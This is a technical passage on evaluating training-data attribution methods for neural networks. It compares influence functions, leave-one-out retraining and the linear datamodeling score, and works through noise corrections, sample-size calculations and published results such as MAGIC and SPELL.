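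Later work gives this defence some empirical support. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, solved the influence-function equation more accurately than EK-FAC does, which brings the estimate closer to the PBRF. They then tested the scores against models retrained on subsets of the data. For a convolutional network, a standard image model, the rank correlation rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 when they averaged the more accurate scores over several models. At least in this case, estimates closer to the PBRF also matched the effects of retraining better.

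Influence functions also have a theoretical link to retraining that doesn't depend on the PBRF. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if training runs for long enough with shrinking steps and settles quickly into a local minimum, the exact derivative of the run with respect to an example's weight approaches the influence-function formula, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof does not require a single best set of parameters. In a small regression task, the correlation between the exact derivative and the formula reached about 0.9 late in training. However, the result applies to a tiny change in an example's weight, and people often stop training large models well before they settle.

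The PBRF is therefore useful for finding faults in an algorithm, but it is a weak basis for saying what would have happened without a document, which is usually what people who ask for attributions want to know. For example, someone who asks whether a model would still have given a dangerous answer if its developers had filtered out certain texts is asking about a model trained from the start on different data. A high correlation with the PBRF can make a score worth testing against retraining, but it can't replace that test.

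## Leave-one-out retraining as the standard of comparison

Koh and Liang checked influence functions against leave-one-out retraining in 2017, and it has been the usual standard for single-example scores since. Scores for neural networks have often matched retraining poorly. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is with the scores or the experiment, because the effect of one example is usually tiny compared with the variation between training runs.

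### The procedure

A careful leave-one-out test has five steps.

1. Fix the training set, the training procedure and the queries.
2. Draw the examples to remove at random, before computing any scores.
3. For each of many seeds, train one model on the full data and one model without each chosen example.
4. For each query and each removed example, take the difference between the two outputs and average it over the seeds.
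5. For each query, correlate these average effects with the attribution scores of the same examples, then average the correlations over the queries.

Researchers have often skipped step 2 and, because retraining takes a lot of compute, used their runs on examples that the method ranks highly. The test then misses any influential example that the method wrongly scored near zero. This selection also changes the correlation. Taking the largest scores in both directions raises it, because the set has few examples in between and even a rough method can tell strongly positive examples from strongly negative ones. Taking only the top of the ranking lowers it, because the remaining differences are small and hard to get right.

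In step 5, the correlation has to be computed separately for each query. Some queries are highly sensitive to any change in the data and also have large scores for every example. Pooling all the queries would therefore produce a high correlation even for a method that can't rank the examples for any single query.

Step 3 requires fresh training, which starts from the initial weights and repeats the whole run. Several well-known tests instead used continued training, which trains the finished model for a while longer without the example. This takes much less compute, but it measures the finished model's sensitivity to the example rather than what the example contributed. It is also an easier test for influence functions, because the parameters stay close to the point where the method makes its approximation.

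The runs in step 3 come in pairs that share a seed, so that the two models start from the same weights and see the remaining data in the same order. If the output has standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, and paired runs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of one difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With unrelated seeds, $\rho$ is zero. Raising $\rho$ to 0.9 makes the variance ten times smaller without changing the average being estimated. But pairing helps only if the two runs stay similar. If removing one example sends training towards a different solution, $\rho$ will be low and pairing will reduce the variance only slightly.

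### From logistic regression to deep networks

Influence functions predict the effect of leave-one-out retraining well when the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression classifier on 55,000 MNIST digits and arbitrarily picked one test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The random seed hardly matters here, because training ends at the same parameters wherever it starts.

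"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" reports a test on a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters. The network was trained for 500,000 steps. Each of the 100 most influential training images was then removed in turn, and training continued from the finished weights for another 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one test image and training images chosen by their scores, and the network was not retrained from scratch.

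In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the result held for other networks. Their simplest experiments used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making the network deeper also lowered it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported that the retraining results could be inaccurate and noisy.

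Two later papers re-examined the testing procedure. K and Søgaard (*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, 2021) used deliberately easy tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and As from Bs with about a thousand training examples or fewer. Their classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate, but the scores still depended on the initial weights, so K and Søgaard recommended reporting expected scores, averaged over runs. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, 2023) reassessed the metrics and procedures behind the earlier finding, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption. Nguyen and colleagues cite all three papers for the observation that one example has so little effect in a large training set that both the scores and the retraining results become noisy.

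### Measuring the noise in the criterion

Nguyen and colleagues studied that noise using training sets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. The three-class version of MNIST, with 150 training and 900 test images, gave 135,000 pairs, and the CIFAR-10 sample, with 500 of each, gave 250,000. Ten runs with five checkpoints each gave 50 sets of parameters trained with each example and 50 trained without it.

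For each pair, they ran a t-test of whether the average effect differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing an average effect at least this large if the true effect were zero, so a high p-value means the effect is hard to distinguish from noise. They applied the same test to the scores from three gradient-based methods. The cosine method in the table scales both gradients to the same length and then takes their dot product.

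| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, new initial weights each run | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, same initial weights, new data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, new initial weights each run | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, same initial weights, new data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

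The numbers are p-values averaged over all pairs. With new initial weights in each run, leave-one-out scores were about as unstable as the influence-function scores they were supposed to check. Fixing the initial weights helped a great deal on MNIST and less on CIFAR-10, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the initial weights were the larger source of variation. Leave-one-out scores were also less stable for larger models. On MNIST with fixed initial weights, their mean p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger, more complex image model.

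The cosine scores varied much less across runs than the effects they were meant to predict. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence and warn practitioners about it. A user who saw the same cosine score in run after run might think it was accurate, even though removing the example would have no consistent effect.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared each method's average scores with the average leave-one-out effect. For the two-layer network on MNIST with new initial weights, they found no correlation for any method. The gradient-based scores did correlate with one another and with the effect of taking one additional training step on the example. Their explanation is that the gradient methods describe a small local change to a finished model, whereas leave-one-out retraining changes the entire run.

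That the gradient methods agree with each other is weak support for any of them. They all use gradients from the same trained models, and *Measured or Real?* (2026) notes that scores computed from one training run share that run's noise, which inflates their correlation. The lack of agreement with leave-one-out is also hard to interpret, because noise in the leave-one-out scores lowers every method's correlation with them.

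Nguyen and colleagues also found that the methods other than cosine predicted how much the leave-one-out effect would vary between runs, although they failed to predict its average. Practitioners may therefore be able to treat instability in a method's scores as a warning that the effect is unstable too. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating methods only on pairs with little noise, which were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. This would make the evaluation more reliable but exclude the great majority of training examples.

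### What an average p-value can tell

An average p-value is a crude measure of noise. A mean of 0.33 could come from pairs that all have p-values near 0.33, or from a mixture in which a third of the pairs have clear effects, with p-values near zero, and the rest have none, with p-values averaging 0.5. Attribution would be useful for some examples in the second case and perhaps for none in the first. The average also depends on the number of retraining runs, because more runs push the p-value of any real effect towards zero without changing the effect or the variation between runs.

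The t-test also has two problems. Nguyen and colleagues compared each of the 50 checkpoints trained with the example to each of the 50 trained without it, and the test treats the 2,500 differences as independent. They come from only ten runs on each side, which tends to make the p-values too small. The test also ignores that the runs with and without the example started from the same weights, which tends to make the p-values too large. The second error seems to be the bigger one for CIFAR-10, where the reported mean p-value is 0.692. A well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5 even if no training example had any effect.

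These p-values still allow a rough estimate of effect size. The test divides the average effect by one fiftieth of the standard deviation of the differences, so a p-value of 0.692 corresponds to an average effect of about 0.8% of that standard deviation, and a p-value of 0.331 to about 1.9%. These estimates are only orders of magnitude, since the mean of many p-values isn't the p-value of a typical pair. But the effect of one image appears to have been small, even in training sets of a few hundred.

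### Noisy, not broken

If effects are this small, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining may be very weak evidence about the quality of the attribution method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in reply to Basu and colleagues, under the heading "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of trained models, so it takes many samples to distinguish the new distribution from the old one. A method's predictions of the shift could be accurate and still barely correlate with the results of individual runs.

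Their evidence comes from a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They removed single training examples, retrained many times, and compared the network's output on a fixed query with the predictions of unrolled differentiation, an exact method that differentiates through the whole training run. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but when they averaged over seeds first, it rose steadily with the number of seeds, approaching 0.9 with hundreds of them. The full-data and retrained models had independent seeds, so the correlation can appear without pairing runs by seed, though pairing reduces the compute needed.

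This is strong evidence that leave-one-out effects can be real and predictable even where a small experiment would not detect them. It plausibly explains why Nguyen and colleagues, with ten runs per group, found no correlation. Their networks and data were different, though, and nobody knows whether a few hundred runs would have been enough to find one.

The argument is weaker as a defence of influence functions. The paper's conference poster attributes their poor leave-one-out results to too few samples in earlier work, but the concrete experiment tested unrolled differentiation, which usually predicts retraining better. The theorem linking the two methods applies only after long training.

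Noise does not explain some of the results that started the dispute. On Iris, Basu and colleagues trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step and so has no random order. They then continued training from the finished parameters instead of starting from new initial weights. Nothing in the comparison was random, so averaging over seeds could not have raised the correlation of 0.508. The influence function and the retraining really did rank the examples differently for that network. Evidently, a low correlation in a leave-one-out test can come from noise or from real disagreement between the scores and the retraining, so it is informative only if the researchers have measured the noise.

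### A test on a language model

Leave-one-out tests on language models are rare because they take so much compute. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran one on GPT-2 small in *LoRIF*, comparing their influence-function method of the same name with an earlier method, LoGRA. LoRIF compresses the gradients it stores, so they take up less space than LoGRA's.

One study used 1,024 passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles as the training set and 487 other passages as queries. Before computing any scores, the researchers drew 50 of the training passages at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of those passages, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 passages this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

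The pairing was unusually strict. All 51 models for a given seed had the same initial weights, the same order of passages and the same division into batches, the small groups of examples processed together. Leaving out a passage reduced its batch from eight passages to seven and didn't change any later batch. Li and colleagues also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and made the hardware's calculations deterministic.

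For each query, they ranked the 50 removed passages by the average change in the query's loss and compared this with the ranking by attribution score. The mean rank correlation was 0.3966 for LoRIF and 0.3648 for LoGRA. Both methods therefore partly predict the effect of individual passages. The passages were chosen at random, which makes them harder to rank than the passages with the most extreme scores.

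The difference between the two methods is less certain than their 95% confidence intervals make it look. The intervals do not overlap, at 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, but Li and colleagues calculated them by resampling only the queries. All 487 queries used the same 50 removed passages and the same 2,550 models. If those passages happened to suit one method, the results for every query would be affected, and resampling the queries would not reveal it. Intervals that also allowed for a different draw of passages and seeds would probably be wider.

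The scores and the measured effects also came from matching seeds. Li and colleagues averaged scores computed on the same 50 full-data models that served as the baseline for the removals. A passage's effect may depend partly on the path training takes with a particular seed, and a score from the same seed can reflect some of that dependence. The correlation with retraining on new seeds could therefore be lower. Vary and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by requiring independent seeds for the scores and the retraining.

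The largest gap is the lack of an estimate of how reliable the averaged effects are. A correlation of 0.40 could mean that the methods are mediocre, or that they are good but averaging over 50 seeds left a lot of noise in the effects. The existing runs could help settle this, because splitting the seeds into two groups of 25 and correlating the groups' average effects would show how reproducible the averages are.

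### How many runs are enough

A sample-size calculation gives an idea of the numbers involved. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Suppose that the loss on a query has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$ between runs, and that removing one example changes the average loss by $\delta = 0.001$. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this effect (a power of 80%) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. With independent seeds, the number of runs needed in each group is

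$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 7.84 \times 50^2 = 39{,}200$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. If the runs are paired by seed and have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2} = 3{,}920$$

The assumed effect is 1.4% of the standard deviation of an unpaired difference, between the two rough values implied by Nguyen and colleagues' p-values. Even with pairing, testing 1,000 examples would take 3,920 × 1,001 runs, or about 3.9 million. Wang and colleagues also warn that a stable estimate of the expected leave-one-out effect may need an extremely large number of runs.

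The required number of runs grows with the square of $\sigma/\delta$, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, estimates that it would need about 11 seeds per group to establish its largest difference in accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. Those differences came from changing the data or the training recipe as a whole, and a single document would normally have a much smaller effect.

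Checking an attribution method is easier than establishing the effect of each example, because errors in individual effects partly cancel in a correlation over many examples. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.001 across examples, and all models with the same seed share its random choices, again with $\rho = 0.9$. Within a query, the average of the full-data runs is the same for every removed example, so it cannot change their ranking. The noise that can change the ranking has variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/R$ for $R$ seeds, which gives the following values.

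| Seeds | Reliability of the average effects | Highest correlation a perfect method could expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability, which is the usual limit that attenuation sets on the correlation. The pattern is similar to the concrete experiment, where the correlation rose from near zero to about 0.9 as the number of seeds increased. The limit of 0.41 for 50 seeds is close to LoRIF's correlation only by coincidence, since the inputs are made up. The true limit in the GPT-2 experiment could be much higher or somewhat lower. Researchers can also estimate the noise from repeated runs and correct the correlation for it, as Vary and colleagues do for tests that remove many examples at once.

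### Reusing the same runs for every example

Most of the compute in leave-one-out retraining goes to training models that are each useful for only one example. In their 2020 work on what neural networks memorise, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang proposed a more efficient design, in which they trained many models on random subsets of the data. They estimated an example's influence as the average output of the models trained with it minus the average output of the models trained without it.

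As with datamodels, each model contributes to the estimate for every example. If each subset contains half of the data, about 39,200 of 78,400 models are trained with any given example and the rest without it, regardless of the dataset's size. Under the illustrative assumptions above, this would match the precision of the unpaired design for every example in the dataset, using about 2% of the compute that the paired design needs for 1,000 examples.

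Part of this saving is lost because the models differ in the rest of their data as well as in their seeds. The size of the loss depends on the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, which Vary and colleagues measured. For CIFAR-10 the ratio was 3.43, so using random subsets makes the total variance only 29% higher than the seed variance. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text the ratio was 0.39, so the total variance is about 3.6 times the seed variance, and the design needs about 3.6 times as many models for the same precision.

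The estimate also differs in meaning because, like a datamodel weight, it describes the example's average effect in random subsets instead of its effect in the full set. An example with close substitutes may therefore have a clear effect in random halves but almost no leave-one-out effect. An example that is useful only in combination with certain others may show a smaller effect in random halves, because those others are often missing. A method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly would score lower on such examples if researchers used random subsets as the criterion. The design is a good check on scores meant to describe subsets, but it can't serve as a replacement for leave-one-out retraining that needs less compute.

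### Effects that involve more than one example

Even if a laboratory had enough compute to measure every leave-one-out effect exactly, an effect of zero would be ambiguous. The model may have learned nothing from the document, or it may have learned information that other documents also contain, as with duplicated examples. A developer who wants to remove a piece of information from the model can ignore the document in the first case, but has to find and delete every document containing that information in the second.

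A large leave-one-out effect can also mislead. Suppose one document introduces a code name for a chemical and another gives instructions that use only the code name. The model needs both to answer a question about the chemical. Without either document it can't answer, so each appears responsible for the whole answer, and adding the two effects counts the same answer twice.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) states the general problem mathematically. Two models can depend on subsets of their training data in different ways and still have the same list of individual scores, so no evaluation that uses only those scores can distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove several examples at once.

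## Removing many examples at once and scoring the predictions

Changing the random seed usually changes a model's output far more than removing one training example does, so leave-one-out tests need many runs. Removing thousands of examples at once produces a change large enough to detect with a few runs. Park and colleagues used this in 2023 to build the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. LDS has become the standard way to compare attribution methods.

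### Computing the score

The LDS takes five steps.

1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of it, usually half.
2. Train *R* models with different seeds on each subset, and average the query's output over them.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by average output, and compute the rank (Spearman) correlation between the two.
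5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every query and average the correlations.

For one query, with subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and seeds $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_R$, the formula is

$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\sum_{z \in S_j} \text{score}(z),\;\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(S_j,\xi_r)\Big), \quad j = 1,\dots,M$$

The same retrained models can be reused for every query and attribution method. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by retraining on 100 subsets with 5 to 100 seeds each, so a single task could take 10,000 models. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, describes even hundreds of retraining runs as a serious obstacle for models that large.

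Larger removals help because their effects are easier to distinguish from the variation between seeds. If individual effects add up, removing a random fraction *p* of *n* examples changes the output by an amount whose variance is $n\,p(1-p)$ times the variance of the individual effects. The table uses the same made-up values as the earlier sample-size calculation, a standard deviation of 0.001 for individual effects and 0.05 between seeds, with 50,000 training examples.

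| Examples removed | Standard deviation of the effect | Seed variance divided by effect variance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 0.022 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.112 | 0.2 |

Bae and colleagues computed the LDS for several subset sizes and found that every method's correlation dropped sharply when only one example was removed. The ranking of the methods was mostly the same at the other sizes, so they used half-size subsets for most tasks.

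### Noise in the retrained models

Even with half the data removed, the average over a few seeds is still noisy. Vary and colleagues worked out how much this lowers the LDS. They write the output of one run as $F(S) + \varepsilon$, where $F(S)$ is the expected output for subset $S$ and $\varepsilon$ is the noise from the seed. If the attribution scores come from independent seeds, the noise has no covariance with the predictions, so the covariance between predictions and outputs stays the same. But the variance of the outputs rises from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$, and a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Therefore

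$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

Spearman described this attenuation in 1904, and $1/(1+\lambda/R)$ is the reliability of the averaged outputs. The earlier median ratios of seed variance to subset variance give $\lambda$ values of 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the question-answering task (QNLI) and 0.39 for the Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The next table shows the formula applied to these values.

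| | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect method, 1 seed per subset | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Perfect method, 5 seeds | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Perfect method, 20 seeds | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Noise-free value of an observed 0.40, 5 seeds | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Raw scores computed with five seeds, a common choice, are not comparable across datasets. For example, if correction raises a method's score from 0.45 to about 0.47 on WikiText-2 and from 0.40 to about 0.52 on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the method appears to work better changes from WikiText-2 to CIFAR-10.

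CIFAR-10 is probably noisier partly because its models start from random weights, whereas in each of the other two tasks, every run fine-tunes the same pretrained model. The ratio also depends on the size of the subsets and the output being measured, so 3.43 won't hold for every CIFAR-10 experiment.

The formula holds for linear (Pearson) correlations, and the LDS uses ranks. Vary and colleagues convert between them with a relation that is exact when predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution:

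$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

The conversion changes little here. It lowers the five-seed limit for CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.75, and an observed 0.40 still corresponds to 0.52. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, the observed difference between the two correlations was within 0.006 of what the normal distribution predicts.

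### Correcting the score

Researchers can reduce attenuation by training with more seeds per subset, but a fixed number of training runs will then cover fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, using an algorithm that requires at least two seeds per subset.

1. For each subset, compute the mean output over its seeds and the variance among them.
2. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate the seed variance.
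3. Compute the variance of the subset means, and subtract the seed variance divided by *R*.
4. Divide the covariance between predictions and subset means by the standard deviation of the predictions and the square root of the corrected variance.

For a query like the median one on CIFAR-10, the seed variance is 3.43 times the true variance between subsets. If the true variance is 1, the subset means over two seeds have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. The algorithm subtracts the 1.715 due to seeds, leaving the true variance of 1. In practice both variances are estimates, so the result can be far off when there are few subsets. It can even be negative, in which case the basic algorithm returns a correlation of zero.

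The advantage grows with the number of training runs. Vary and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where *N* is the total number of runs. For plain averaging with the best choice of *R*, their bound shrinks only as $1/N^{1/3}$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many runs with the correction and eight times as many without it. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds.

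The correction can also reproduce the conventional, attenuated score for comparison with older papers. Vary and colleagues used two seeds per subset and matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed evaluation with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs.

The attribution scores are noisy too, and the same kind of formula describes the gain from averaging them over independent repetitions. If *c* is the ratio of noise to signal in the summed scores, moving from *K* repetitions to *E* multiplies the expected correlation by

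$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

In most cases, two repetitions were enough to predict the LDS of larger averages to within 0.008, but a noisy variant of TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five. Noise in the attribution scores is part of the method's performance and belongs in its LDS, because anyone who uses the method receives those noisy scores. Noise in the retrained models should be treated differently, because it comes from the experimenter's limited budget and has nothing to do with the method.

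The third error comes from using a limited number of subsets, which makes the sample rank correlation too low on average. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias because it has the same direction for nearly all of them. The bias is $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of subsets, $\rho$ is the true rank correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If the linear correlation is 0.5 and the data are normal, $\rho$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33. The bias is then −0.09 with four subsets, −0.014 with 32 and −0.004 with 100.

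Vary and colleagues remove this bias with an estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction gave the same accuracy as 96 without it, and four subsets gave an error of 3.2% relative to a reference score from 300 subsets. Each subset's output was an average over 40 seeds, so the four-subset result required 160 trained models.

Vary and colleagues released "retraining banks" that hold the outputs of models they had already trained, perhaps the most useful product of this work. The CIFAR-10 bank covers 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, and the QNLI and WikiText-2 banks each cover 400 subsets with 20 seeds per subset, for a total of 28,000 training runs. Researchers can compute a new attribution method's LDS on these tasks without retraining anything, as long as they apply the method to the same training data and procedure.

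### Near-perfect prediction of a single run

The highest scores so far come from MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through a whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and predicted the loss on test images. The average rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the retrained models' losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data with 1% removed. MAGIC's correlation there was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

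MAGIC's score of 0.96 is not comparable with the 0.40 or 0.50 that other papers report for CIFAR-10. Those papers average the retrained outputs over seeds and try to predict that average, so the remaining noise keeps even a perfect method below 1. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed, so the retrained outputs have no noise and a perfect method could score 1. The methods also differ in what they predict. A run's response to losing some data depends partly on its seed, and MAGIC captures that seed-specific part because it analyses that run. TRAK and EK-FAC, the methods in the comparison, mostly aim to predict behaviour common to all runs. Even a perfect prediction of the average response would miss the seed-specific part and score below 1, so some of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 exists because the methods have different targets.

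MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, because its predictions are linear extrapolations. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test over ten seeds on CIFAR-10 and found an LDS of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both removal sizes. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning took only 256 small steps from a fixed pretrained model, so removing data could not move the parameters far.

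MAGIC's result is still impressive for the problem it addresses. The average of its predictions over many seeds should also predict the average response, but Ilyas and Engstrom report tests only on single runs.

MAGIC's main disadvantage is that each query requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times the compute of the training run. TRAK and EK-FAC use more compute for a single query, but they can reuse most of that work for later queries. Scoring the 2,000 queries in the CIFAR-10 retraining bank with MAGIC would take as much compute as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, close to the 12,000 runs used to build the bank.

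Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a single backward pass can process a weighted sum of queries and return the same weighted sum of their scores. Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, make a limited number of these passes, each paired with a forward pass, and reconstruct every query's scores from the results. MAGE chooses the weights to reduce the total squared error over all scores. SPELL chooses them so that each query counts equally, as it does in the LDS. With 500 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the data removed, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 from 50 passes and 0.45 from 100, compared with 0.91 for exact scores from 500. It beat the other practical methods with both 50 and 100 passes, but was still much less accurate than the exact scores.

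### What a high score can hide

The comparison of MAGE and SPELL also shows that a method can have a higher LDS despite a much larger overall error in its scores. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 passes, MAGE recovered the whole table of scores with a relative error of 0.0045, compared with 0.458 for SPELL, yet SPELL had the higher LDS. Training data affected some queries far more than others. The magnitude of a query's scores varied by a factor of more than 100 million, and the most affected quarter of queries accounted for 99.2% of the total squared influence. MAGE reconstructed that quarter almost exactly but did badly on the queries that the data barely affected. For the least affected quarter, its LDS was 0.35, compared with 0.59 for SPELL.

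The LDS gives all these queries the same weight because a rank correlation ignores the size of effects. A developer who wants good predictions for every query should prefer SPELL, but one who cares about the outputs that a change in the data could really alter should prefer MAGE, despite its lower score.

The LDS doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether the predicted changes have the right size, for the same reason. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the LDS unchanged. In practice, the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot as the true losses. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of two datasets gives the lower loss, but such predictions can't be used to tell whether removing a publisher's books would raise the loss by 1% or by 50%, even if their LDS is high.

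Summing the scores in step 3 relies on a further assumption, that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Shapley values and datamodels make this assumption explicitly, and influence functions make it implicitly through a first-order approximation. Quirke and colleagues state it as a premise of the methods in their software. The assumption fails when examples overlap. For the two identical examples discussed earlier, perfectly accurate leave-one-out scores predict no difference between a subset with both copies and a subset with neither. A method can therefore measure its own target without error and still get a low LDS.

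*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* compares additive scores with models that predict the output of a subset directly and can represent joint effects. In one experiment, the additive scores had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the outcomes. The paper concludes that direct predictions preserve more of the joint effects. The same retrained models could be used to test these methods too, with the direct prediction replacing the sum in step 3.

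Half-size subsets create a related mismatch, because the usual LDS tests predictions about models trained on half the data, while someone asking about deleting one document wants to know about a model trained on nearly all of it. The stable rankings that Bae and colleagues found are some evidence that a method that does well at one subset size does well at others. They are weaker evidence that its accuracy stays the same, since MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 changed considerably between removing 1% and 5% of the data.

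Researchers could also use the retraining banks to test predictions about the spread of a model's outputs, which the LDS does not measure. With 20 or 40 runs per subset, they could estimate each subset's output variance and check whether a method predicts it, although a variance estimated from 40 runs has a standard error of more than 20%.

For someone investigating a particular output, the worst examples to miss may be the few most influential ones. Chen and colleagues show that if effects are additive and there is no noise, the linear version of the LDS equals the ordinary correlation between estimated and true scores over all training examples. Under those conditions, a method can miss the most influential examples and still score well. Suppose ten examples each have an effect of 1, and the other 49,990 have effects scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten contribute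 only 2% of the total variance, so a method that gives them a score of zero but gets every other score exactly right would have a correlation of 0.99.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

A more direct test for such cases is to remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain and measure how much the output changes. In the invented case above, removing the ten examples with the largest true effects changes the output by 10. If the other effects follow a normal distribution, removing the ten that the faulty method ranks highest would change it by only about 3.8.

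Bae and colleagues ran this test on image and text classifiers. They picked 100 test examples that the model classified correctly with all five seeds. For each test example and each attribution method, they removed the training examples with the largest positive scores, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the model misclassified the test example on average. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods.

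On CIFAR-10, the removal test and the LDS ranked different methods first. When Bae and colleagues averaged scores over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, but it did best in the removal test even on CIFAR-10. The results can differ because the LDS depends on the sum of thousands of mostly small effects, while the removal test depends only on the top of the ranking. Removing a group together also captures joint effects. If a method ranks ten near-copies of an image at the top, the test removes all ten, whereas removing only one would let the model learn from the other nine.

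The removal test requires much more compute for each comparison, because every query and every method needs its own retrained models. Comparing five methods on 100 queries with three seeds takes 1,500 training runs for each number of examples removed. The test also ignores negative scores, and a method can do well just by selecting examples of the same class as the query. If the top 1,000 examples for a photograph of a dog are all dogs, removing them leaves fewer dogs in the training set, and the model may misclassify the photograph even if those dogs were no more important than any others. Removing random examples of the same class would be a suitable control.

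### When unjustified choices score better

A result from image generators is a difficult case for both the theory and the metric. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It is trained to predict the noise added to images, and its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To attribute this loss, TRAK would naturally use its gradient.

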